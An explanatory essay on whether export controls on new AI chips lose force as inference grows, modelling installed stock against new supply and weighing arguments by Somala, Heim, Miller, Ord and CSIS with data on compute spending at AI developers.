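# Installed AI chips, new chips and inference: whether supply controls lose their force

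## Training, inference and controls on chip supply

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic behind AI models. Developers use these chips to build models, and they and their customers use them again every time a model answers a question. Supply controls are limits on making, exporting or selling new AI chips or the tools that make them. The United States has applied broad controls to China since October 2022. Supply controls affect the flow of chips, meaning the capacity that buyers add each year, but have much less effect on the installed stock, meaning the total capacity of chips already in working order. How much this difference matters depends on how people use the chips.

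### AI chips and H100-equivalents

Current AI runs on neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip can do a great many of these at once. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022.

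Counting chips is not very informative, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents instead, using the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. (Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format now common in both training and inference.) A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2025 came to 460,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly three quarters of an H100 each.

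H100-equivalents ignore memory, which matters a good deal for inference. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind, sits beside the processor and holds the model while the chip works on it. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. Yet the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and can read 4.8 terabytes a second against 3.35. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. The choice of measure makes a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a reasonable way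 to measure the size of a stock of chips, but they are not enough to work out how much text it can produce.

### One model from pre-training to its users

A language model might have 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it produces. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, and inference is running the trained model to produce outputs.

Training begins with pre-training. The chips feed the model a vast body of text, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software nudges the parameters to make the prediction a little better. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token. With 10 trillion tokens of text, the model needs

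6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, well below its peak, would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them would need 17 days if none had to wait for the others.

That proviso is hard to meet. Each group of chips works on a different batch of text, and at the end of every step the groups have to combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step can begin. A step may last a few seconds, and a run may have hundreds of thousands of them. The model is also too big for one chip, so each chip in a group holds part of it and exchanges intermediate results with the others many times per step. One slow connection can leave thousands of chips idle. This is why developers usually put a training cluster in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that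 concentrating chips in large data centres reduces the losses from communication.

A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but rather unreliable at carrying out tasks. Reinforcement learning, the later part of training, is meant to make it more reliable. The developer gives the model tasks whose results can be scored, such as programming exercises with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

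Producing a rollout is inference, and a small group of chips can do it without exchanging data with the groups producing other rollouts. Adjusting the parameters requires the same close coordination between chips as pre-training. The chips producing rollouts must regularly send them to the chips adjusting the parameters and receive updated parameters in return. At one byte per parameter, each copy of the imaginary model is 100 gigabytes, which is a lot to send often but far less than the constant traffic inside a pre-training cluster. So a developer who is still building a model may already be using many chips for inference.

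The operator then puts the model into service by loading copies of it onto chips and sending users' requests to them. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the hypothetical model takes 2 × 10^14 operations, which is half a second of an H100's time at the rate assumed above.

Real answers take longer than that, mainly because of memory. The chip reads the user's request all at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. But it writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write. Operators recover much of the loss by producing tokens for many users with each pass through the parameters. The amount of memory matters too. One H200 can hold the 100 gigabytes of the imaginary model, with some space left for the users' conversations, while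 an H100 cannot and has to share the model with a second chip. Larger models may need dozens of chips with fast links between them. But groups of chips that hold separate copies don't need to exchange data, whatever their size, so one copy can run in Texas and another in Norway, each serving different users.

### Test-time compute

An operator can also use more computation during inference on a single task to get a better answer, which is called test-time compute. There are two main ways to use it, illustrated here with a mathematics question: in how many ways can 30 dominoes cover a 3-by-20 board?

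If the model replies at once, in about ten tokens, it has to produce a six-digit number without any working, and is likely to get it wrong.

The model might instead reason at length before it replies. A 3-by-2 board has 3 coverings and a 3-by-4 board has 11. With some effort, the model can find that each later count is four times the previous count, minus the count before that, so the 3-by-6 board has 4 × 11 − 3 = 41. Applying this rule eight times gives the answer, 413,403. If false starts and checking bring the total to 5,000 tokens, the model has used about 500 times as much computation as for the short reply.

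The operator can also run the whole process 100 times, with some randomness in each attempt, and take the most common answer. That takes 500,000 tokens, or about 10^17 operations, which is 50,000 times as many as the short reply and about four minutes of arithmetic on one H100. Where a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests, one success among the hundred attempts is enough.

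The parameters are the same in all three cases, so any improvement comes from running the model more, on chips that may have been installed before anyone trained it. The two methods use those chips differently. A long chain of reasoning has to run in order because each token depends on the ones before it, so a fast chip finishes much sooner than a slow one. Separate attempts can run at the same time on different machines, which don't need to be connected until someone compares the answers.

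AI agents write code, run it, read the errors and try again, which uses a lot of test-time compute. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long agentic work of this sort now dominates the traffic on chips that serve customers.

### What supply controls act on

Few companies handle an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a designer such as Nvidia spends a year or more on the layout of a leading chip. It then sends the design files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly at its plants in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in the final package. The foundry and the memory makers depend on specialised machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most complex of these, the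 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment to the United States, Europe and Japan.

A government can apply a control at any of these points. It can restrict sales of finished chips, memory or chipmaking tools, or forbid foundries to make advanced chips for certain customers. Because these points are partly substitutes for one another, a control on finished chips alone leaves other ways to get them. Huawei could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could design its own. You and colleagues note that it relied on TSMC for logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and on imported high-bandwidth memory, until the United States tightened the relevant rules. Controls on tools work more slowly, by limiting the factories that China could build to replace TSMC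 and the foreign memory makers.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why AI chips are easier to control than software. Large data centres are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Computing capacity is quantifiable, and the chip supply chain is extremely concentrated.

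The last of these seems to matter most, and it applies far more to new chips than to old ones. A regulator can limit next year's supply by dealing with one foundry, three memory makers and a few equipment firms. To act on chips sold three years ago, it would first have to find them, and they may now be spread across many buildings, owners and jurisdictions. Smugglers evade even the controls on new chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median figure of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total computing capacity.

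American policy has changed direction several times. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A year later its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those limits, and controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration extended the existing controls in April to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and announced in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It partly relaxed the controls later that year. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption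 of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. In November 2026 the government formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also began to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, a change that the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The same month Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even where it had approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

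Sources describe the purpose of the chip controls differently. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes the November rule as a step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips. Morrison Foerster describes the longer effort as an attempt to keep Chinese companies from the computing power they need to develop and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. Limiting new chips makes sense if the aim is to hinder training, because the largest training runs need big, closely connected clusters of recent chips. Deployment depends less on such clusters, since separate copies of a model can run on separate groups of chips, and chips no longer used for frontier training often stay in use for years.

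A growing part of what AI can do depends on how much computation people spend running models. If AI's effects depend more on running models than on training them, the chips already installed may matter more, and limits on new ones less. The standard argument that old chips soon cease to matter is that the world's new capacity doubles about every nine months and quickly dwarfs whatever came before. That argument took shape when a model's abilities seemed to depend mainly on how much computation went into training it.

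## The stock and flow argument, and the case that inference breaks it

The claim that new chips soon dwarf old ones rests on a short calculation. Most people on both sides of the debate about inference could accept the calculation, but they disagree about what follows from it.

### A stock after a cutoff

Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents of working AI chips. Each year it loses a fraction δ of them, the retirement rate, as chips fail or their owners switch them off. Without controls, it would buy enough new chips to multiply its stock by a growth factor g every year. If g is 3 and δ is 0.1, the country loses 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and buys 2.1 million, which brings its stock to 3 million.

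Now suppose a supply control stops every new chip. After t years the country has only the survivors of its original stock, (1 − δ)^t million H100-equivalents. Without the control it would have had g^t million. Dividing the first by the second gives the counterfactual share, which is an actor's stock under a control as a fraction of the stock it would have had without one:

counterfactual share = ((1 − δ)/g)^t

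With g = 3 and δ = 0.1, the term in the outer brackets is 0.3, so the share is 30 percent after one year and 9 percent after two. Most of this decline comes from growth. If the country would have expanded its stock by only half each year, so that g = 1.5, the share is 60 percent after one year and 36 percent after two.

Real controls leak. Huawei's output in China came to about 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, as You and colleagues estimate. Smugglers bring in more, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimates. Suppose, then, that a fraction q of the lost inflow still arrives, and that q is a quarter. In the first year the country gets 525,000 H100-equivalents instead of 2.1 million. Together with the 900,000 survivors that makes 1.425 million, or about 48 percent of the 3 million it would have had. In general the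 share is

q + (1 − q) × ((1 − δ)/g)^t

which is about 32 percent after two years and tends to q, or 25 percent, after that. In the long run the share depends only on the leak, and the chips that the country owned at the start drop out of the calculation.

| Years after cutoff | Stock left after a full cutoff (millions) | Share, g = 3 | Share, g = 1.5 | Share, g = 3, a quarter of the inflow arrives |
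|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 30% | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 3% | 22% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1% | 13% | 26% |

This kind of supply control slows or stops growth but leaves most of the existing capacity in place, even as the country's share collapses. Two years after a complete cutoff, the country still has 810,000 of its original million H100-equivalents and can do most of what it could on the first day. In the leaky case, it has 2.9 million, nearly three times what it started with, although its share has dropped to a third.

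When growth is fast, the retirement rate hardly affects the share: raising δ from 0.1 to 0.3 with g = 3 lowers the two-year figure from 9 percent to 5. It has a much larger effect on how many of the old chips remain. After five years, a country that loses a tenth of its chips annually has 59 percent of them left, while one that loses three tenths has 17 percent. If the old stock is what counts, then how long chips last matters a good deal, and that depends on economics as well as hardware failure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* argues that the chips OpenAI rents stay in its fleet for several years because the company mostly signs long contracts.

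A country that sees a cutoff coming can also stockpile chips. If it doubles its stock just before the control begins, every share in the two full-cutoff columns doubles. That delays the decline by about seven months with g = 3 and about sixteen months with g = 1.5. Stockpiling is therefore a rather weak defence in a fast-growing market, though it works much better in a slow one.

### How fast the stock grows

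Two growth rates are in circulation, one for new sales and one for the stock, and it's easy to mix them up.

The nine-month doubling time is for sales. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when buyers rushed to get the new H100, it had grown roughly sixfold. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had just started shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had not yet recorded any sales from it.

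The stock has recently grown a little faster than sales. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025, while buyers added 2.7 times as much capacity as they had in 2024. The total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, and buyers had added roughly 13 million of those that year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

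The two rates converge if sales grow at a steady rate. Ignoring retirements, if sales grow 2.5-fold from 13 million to about 33 million in 2026, the stock would rise from 20 million to 53 million. That is 2.7-fold growth, and the following year's would be 2.6-fold. A value of g somewhat below 3 therefore seems reasonable for the world at present. At g = 2.5, a full cutoff would leave a share of 36 percent after one year and 13 percent after two.

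Not all of these chips are running, because cloud companies need time to install what they buy. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Buyers subject to a new cutoff would keep installing chips they had already received, so their working stock would still grow for some months.

The formula for the counterfactual share also gives the age distribution of a growing stock. The stock t years ago was smaller by a factor of g^t, and a fraction (1 − δ)^t of it survives, so chips more than t years old make up ((1 − δ)/g)^t of the present total. This explains Epoch AI's remark that the last two years of shipments would dominate the stock even if chips lasted forever. With g = 3 and no retirements, they make up eight ninths of it. The sales data fit this quite well. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates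 for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, around 8 percent of the total two years later, although they cover only Nvidia and Google for those years. Turnover was slower over the longer period from 2019, when Nvidia's total capacity grew about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips tended to fall below half of the company's total around four years after its introduction.

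All of this depends on chip sales continuing to grow, and they might not. If sales stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would grow 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and more slowly after that. A country cut off completely at the end of 2025 would then have, two years later, about 40 percent of the stock it would have had if it had kept growing with the world. Yearly spending on chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product, and Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that rapid growth is not guaranteed after that year. If construction levelled off, the installed stock would matter far more, whatever people used it for.

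The g in the formula is the growth rate of the controlled actor's stock, which may differ from the world's. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, so a cutoff would have left it with 5 percent of the stock it would otherwise have had after two years. A country whose companies were reluctant to invest would have lost much less. Nobody can observe how fast a controlled country's stock would have grown without controls, so any estimate of how much controls have reduced it rests partly on a guess.

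### The largest cluster and the total

An actor's position can be measured by its total capacity or by the largest cluster it can put together. The largest cluster was the more natural measure when frontier AI seemed to depend mainly on training. A training run needs a certain number of closely connected chips, and a shortfall has a disproportionate effect because the developer has to wait much longer or train a smaller model.

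The largest cluster has grown faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents that month to 470,000 in December 2025 and 760,000 in late May 2026, with a site of 1.1 million expected that July. Even the largest sites are still a small fraction of the world's operational capacity, with the largest holding about 3 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was then using some 1.7 million H100-equivalents, spread over many sites.

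A country with far fewer chips in total can therefore match the largest site by putting its chips in one place. This is the main point of *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Harithas projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but argued that the competition depends on whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to keep up, not on national totals. He thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace up to several hundred thousand. He expected the approach to fail later, when a single frontier model might need millions.

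Gathering chips in one place would gain some time after a cutoff, but not much, because the size of the record cluster grows quickly. At the end of 2025, the million H100-equivalents in the example would have made a cluster twice the size of the record. After a full cutoff, that cluster would have held its lead for about seven months.

The CSIS argument is entirely about training. Its evidence is the number of chips that developers used for past models and the number they may need by 2030, and its emphasis on concentration is probably right for training. That emphasis doesn't apply to serving a model to users, because separate groups of chips can each run their own copy, so the total number of chips is the better measure. A country with many scattered chips could benefit, since it wouldn't need to bring them together. But the manoeuvre that Harithas describes would no longer help, because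 moving chips into one building doesn't increase the number of tokens they can produce.

### The argument that the installed stock is enough

The case against supply controls starts from this difference between training and inference. It has five steps:

1. A growing part of AI's effect on the world comes from inference.
2. Longer thinking by an existing model can replace the training of a newer one.
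3. Older chips are good enough for inference.
4. Scattered chips are good enough for inference.
5. So an actor's installed stock decides what it can do with AI, and controls on new chips lose much of their force.

The analyst Venkat Somala makes nearly the whole argument in *Ban the H20*, but draws a different lesson from it. The article appeared in the newsletter ChinaTalk when Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China. He supports the first premise with reasoning models, which improve with more inference, and agents, which use it persistently as they work. He also argues that if agents can propose and run AI experiments, whoever has more inference capacity can explore more ideas at once, which would also speed up the development of new models.

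Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a rule of thumb for the second premise. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord therefore counts each tenfold increase in inference as about a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 of a power of ten). By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27. Ord cautions that many methods stop improving well before such multiples, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

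The third premise rests mostly on memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text and has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed between chip generations. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70 percent of the inference performance of a current one. Chinese companies bought large numbers of A100, A800 and H800 chips in 2022 and 2023, and he expects these chips to remain useful for inference much longer than for training.

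The fourth premise matters here because many of those chips are also in the wrong places for training. During China's "Hundred Model War" of 2023, many firms bought chips to build their own models and then gave up. Somala cites An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who observed that many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were disconnected groups in different locations. Such groups are poorly suited to training a frontier model but can run copies of a finished one. The Forethought essay likewise predicts that scaling up inference would reduce the need for single huge data centres.

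Somala sees the durability of installed chips as a reason to tighten export controls sooner rather than abandon them. He estimates that controls on AI hardware usually take one to two years to have their full effect, and longer for inference because older chips stay useful. Nvidia, for example, designed the H800 to fall just within the original American limits, and Chinese buyers stocked up on it until the rules changed in October 2023. Somala argues that if a chip bought today will still be producing tokens years from now, each month of delay in restricting it matters more, so the United States should ban the H20 quickly.

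The fifth step confuses the two quantities in the table. Suppose the first four premises are entirely true, so that old and scattered chips are as good as new ones per H100-equivalent. After two years, the country in the example can then use all 810,000 of its remaining H100-equivalents. But the premises don't give it any more chips. It still has 9 percent of the chips it would have had, so it can produce 9 percent of the tokens.

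Training a frontier model in a reasonable time takes a rough minimum number of chips, and a small stock may fall short of it. Inference needs only enough chips to run one copy of the model, which is a few or a few dozen, and each further group of chips adds some output. A country with a tenth of the chips therefore gets a tenth of the benefit from inference, whereas it might have got none from training.

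The other consequence concerns how to measure growth. If new chips are much better than old ones at arithmetic but only a little better at inference, inference capacity grows more slowly than the stock in H100-equivalents. The relevant g is then smaller, so the share falls more slowly. Somala's figure of 60 to 70 percent would support this. It would be the best argument for a conclusion like the fifth step, but Epoch AI's recent measurements of agentic inference show capacity growing faster than arithmetic.

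Under the second premise, an actor that relies more on longer thinking in place of training also runs out of chips sooner, which is often left out of the argument. By the Forethought rule, making up for a training run ten times larger takes about 27 times as much inference on every task. A country that cannot train the newer model may be able to imitate it, but only for about one twenty-seventh as many tasks.

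### The argument that inference strengthens controls

RAND researcher Lennart Heim and *Chip War* author Chris Miller discussed this with host Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, recorded at the end of 2024. They accepted that inference was becoming more important but drew the opposite conclusion.

Heim argued that if a model used to answer in one second and now thinks for ten, it occupies its chips for ten times as long, so the same chips serve fewer people. Schneider inferred that countries would need far more computing capacity than before to get the same economic or military value from AI, and that inference therefore made the case for export controls even stronger. Heim agreed. He also saw reasoning as an addition to pre-training, since larger models tend to reason better, so he expected a country short of chips to be at a disadvantage in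 both.

The Forethought essay makes a similar calculation, though export controls are not its subject. When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run perhaps millions of copies at once. If each task then needs a hundred times as much inference, the developer can run only 1 percent as many. The essay infers that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would become less valuable to their users, and that stolen parameters would become less valuable to a thief, because someone with the parameters but few chips could not do much with them.

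Heim described the advantage of having more chips in terms of labour, saying that ten times the compute is essentially ten times as many AI agents working for you. The same figure comes up in a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. David Manheim argued in *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* that the gains from AI will go to whoever makes the best use of it, and that chips will end up wherever they are most profitable. He thought a ban works mostly like a tax. A commenter who works on chip policy replied that with ten times the chips, the United States would have ten times as many agents as China, even if their models were equally good. Manheim later changed part of his view, saying that export controls probably would matter, though he still doubted that policies on where to make chips would.

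According to Heim, the shortage can also reinforce itself. A company that can serve one million users instead of ten million earns less, so it has less to spend on chips for its next model, and it collects less data to learn from. Its researchers also run fewer experiments, so they find fewer ways to use chips more efficiently. The formula for the counterfactual share omits these effects because it takes g as given and counts only chips.

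Longer thinking doesn't by itself change the share of tasks a country can do. If every task takes ten times as much inference for everybody, a country with 9 percent of the chips it would have had without controls can still do 9 percent of the tasks it could otherwise have done. A country with spare capacity loses little when it can't buy more chips, but longer thinking makes spare capacity less likely. Heim and Schneider's argument therefore depends on demand for inference exceeding supply.

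The evidence on this was mixed when they spoke. Miller mentioned reports that GPUs were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggested either that China had enough chips or that few people wanted to use them. He added that Chinese technology companies, except ByteDance, had not steadily increased their investment in AI infrastructure as their American rivals had. Both observations would be consistent with controls not yet being the main constraint there.

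Scarcity has become more apparent since then, at least worldwide. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. It also noted that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year by May, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding rapidly. In such a market almost every additional chip has a ready use, which supports Heim's side of the argument. This doesn't settle the matter for China, where demand and prices may differ.

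Heim conceded that the controls could take time to have an effect. He expected DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stay competitive for some time with stockpiles like the 20,000 A100s it reportedly acquired before the controls tightened. Training runs at the time used around 20,000 chips, which a Chinese company could still obtain. He wondered whether the controls would affect deployment first, if many Chinese users adopted these models and there were too few chips to serve them. He also thought that American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory probably hurt deployment more than training, because deployment needs more memory, though he didn't think this was the rules' stated purpose.

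He also did not think that controls could keep any particular capability out of reach permanently. A task that once took 500 GPU-hours might now take 100, and the computing time needed for a given task keeps falling. A stock of chips that shrinks by a tenth each year can therefore do more of that task every year. This is the strongest part of the case for the installed stock, and the argument about ten times as many agents does not address it.

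Miller asked whether the reason for the controls was changing as a result. A government concerned about training could say that it wanted to stop an adversary from building a certain kind of system, but controls aimed at how much AI a country can run have more to do with its general productivity. Heim answered that it depended, and that the reasoning had already evolved, since discussions of the controls hardly mentioned frontier AI in 2022 and began to in 2023. When he later discussed which uses of AI were most worrying, he said he expected a shortage of chips to be a major factor for highly advanced agents. But many national security applications need less computation, and he thought that China might already be ahead in some fields, such as computer vision.

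## How much compute goes to inference, in products and inside training

The argument against supply controls begins with the premise that a growing part of AI's effect on the world comes from inference. Nobody can measure that effect directly, but estimates of how developers divide their chips between uses give a rough idea. These estimates are easy to misread because most of them separate research from serving customers, and much of what counts as research is also inference.

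### Inference for customers, for training and for research

The most familiar use of inference is serving customers. Developers also run models to produce material for training. This includes generating rollouts and synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from), and grading answers that no automatic test can check. More recently, researchers at AI companies have begun to hand much of their own programming and analysis to AI agents.

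In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. Inference at deployment improves the answer to one task, and the operator has to spend compute again on the next. Inference during training improves the model itself, so the developer spends that compute once and every later copy of the model benefits, whatever chips it runs on.

Suppose a developer has the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model attempt a million problems 100 times each, at 5,000 tokens per attempt. That takes about 10^23 operations, or three days on a thousand H100s if memory doesn't slow them down. If training on the best attempts lets the model solve in one try what used to take a hundred, the developer saves 99 attempts on every later question of that kind. After about a million such questions, the developer has saved as much compute as the original attempts used.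 Real gains are rarely so large, but the developer is still using compute once, up front, to save some on each later question.

Ord expected inference at deployment and inference during training to have different consequences. His point that a copied model is worth little without chips to run it applies to inference at deployment. He found the effects of inference during training harder to predict. It might revive pre-training by supplying new text to learn from, and it might also allow a loop in which a model thinks at length, the developer trains it to reach the same answers quickly, and the improved model then thinks at length again. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in roughly this way, and Ord thought a general version could be a form of recursive self-improvement.

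For chip controls, inference at deployment differs from inference during training mainly in whose chips a country can use. A country has to supply or rent all the chips for its own inference at deployment, but it can get some of the benefit of inference during training from other people's chips, by downloading an open-weight model or learning from a foreign model's answers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) discusses the case of MiniMax, a Chinese developer that Anthropic says extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. MiniMax did not need its own chips to generate those answers.

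Research agents use inference in a way that resembles both products and training. They answer requests one at a time, as a product does, but their work may produce a better model.

### What developers spend on research and on serving

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving in 2024, and divided it about evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's cloud computing bill at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Denain and Wu attribute about $5 billion of the 2024 bill to research, which leaves about $1.8 billion for serving. An even split in 2025 would mean about $8 billion for each, so spending on serving would have grown about 4.5-fold in a year and spending on research 1.6-fold.

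The figures for Anthropic are less direct. Epoch AI relies on reports by the news site The Information that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin leaves costs of $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI counts as inference. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, come from documents that both companies published when they went public in January 2026.

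| Company and period | Research and training | Serving | Serving's share of the two | Final training runs as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 22.6% |
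| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 12.3% |

The last column covers slightly different periods. A final training run is the one that produces a released model, and it includes reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations the final training run took for each model the two Chinese companies released, converted these into chip-hours, and priced an hour at $1.50 to $3.00. MiniMax's share is high mainly because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. The rest of the research money went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

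These figures are shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, at three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, less than a quarter of research compute spending went to final runs, which are what people usually mean by "training".

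Anthropic has grown too fast since 2025 for last year's split to be a safe guide. Its stock market filing reports a combined compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. In the first half of 2026 the combined expense, which includes training, was 55 cents per dollar of revenue, so serving cost at most that much. In 2025 serving alone took about 60 cents, if Epoch AI's derivation is right. In that case serving has become cheaper relative to revenue, but its share of compute could have risen or fallen.

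The common claim that inference takes two thirds of all AI compute deserves little weight, because it usually comes without a method or a clear statement of what it covers. The share could change a great deal depending on which compute is counted. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading American developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of all the capacity sold by then. Much of the rest belongs to cloud customers or runs older kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose advertisements, and the split at OpenAI is not evidence of how that capacity is used.

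### Inference inside reinforcement learning

Inference's share of reinforcement learning depends on whether one counts operations or time. The usual estimate is 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to learn from it, where N is the number of parameters. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer learns once from every rollout.

Generating rollouts takes much more than a quarter of the time, because memory slows it down. Suppose the chips reach 4 percent of their peak speed while they generate rollouts and 30 percent while they adjust the parameters. If we measure time by the number of operations a chip could do at peak speed, each token takes 2N/0.04 = 50N to generate and 6N/0.3 = 20N to train on, so the chips spend about 70 percent of their time on inference. Their average speed over the whole process is 11 percent of the peak. This is within the 5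 to 20 percent that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning in their main text, though their appendix has a lower range of 1 to 10 percent. For pre-training they assume 15 to 35 percent.

This matters more as reinforcement learning grows. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the whole training run took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which made it the largest known at the time. If xAI meant that the two stages used the same number of operations, and pre-training ran at 25 percent of peak speed, then reinforcement learning occupied the chips for more than twice as long as pre-training. Generating rollouts would have taken about half of all the chip time. If xAI meant that the two stages used equal chip time, rollouts would have taken about 36 percent of the total.

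Those percentages depend on assumed speeds, and a developer with better software could lower them. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so Grok 4 is an unusually open case. But it is hard to find realistic assumptions under which inference is a minor part of a run like this.

### Agents that do research

Inference by research agents was negligible at the start of 2026 and has grown extremely fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of agent inference a day at customer prices. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Until June, their total running time had been less than the time humans worked.

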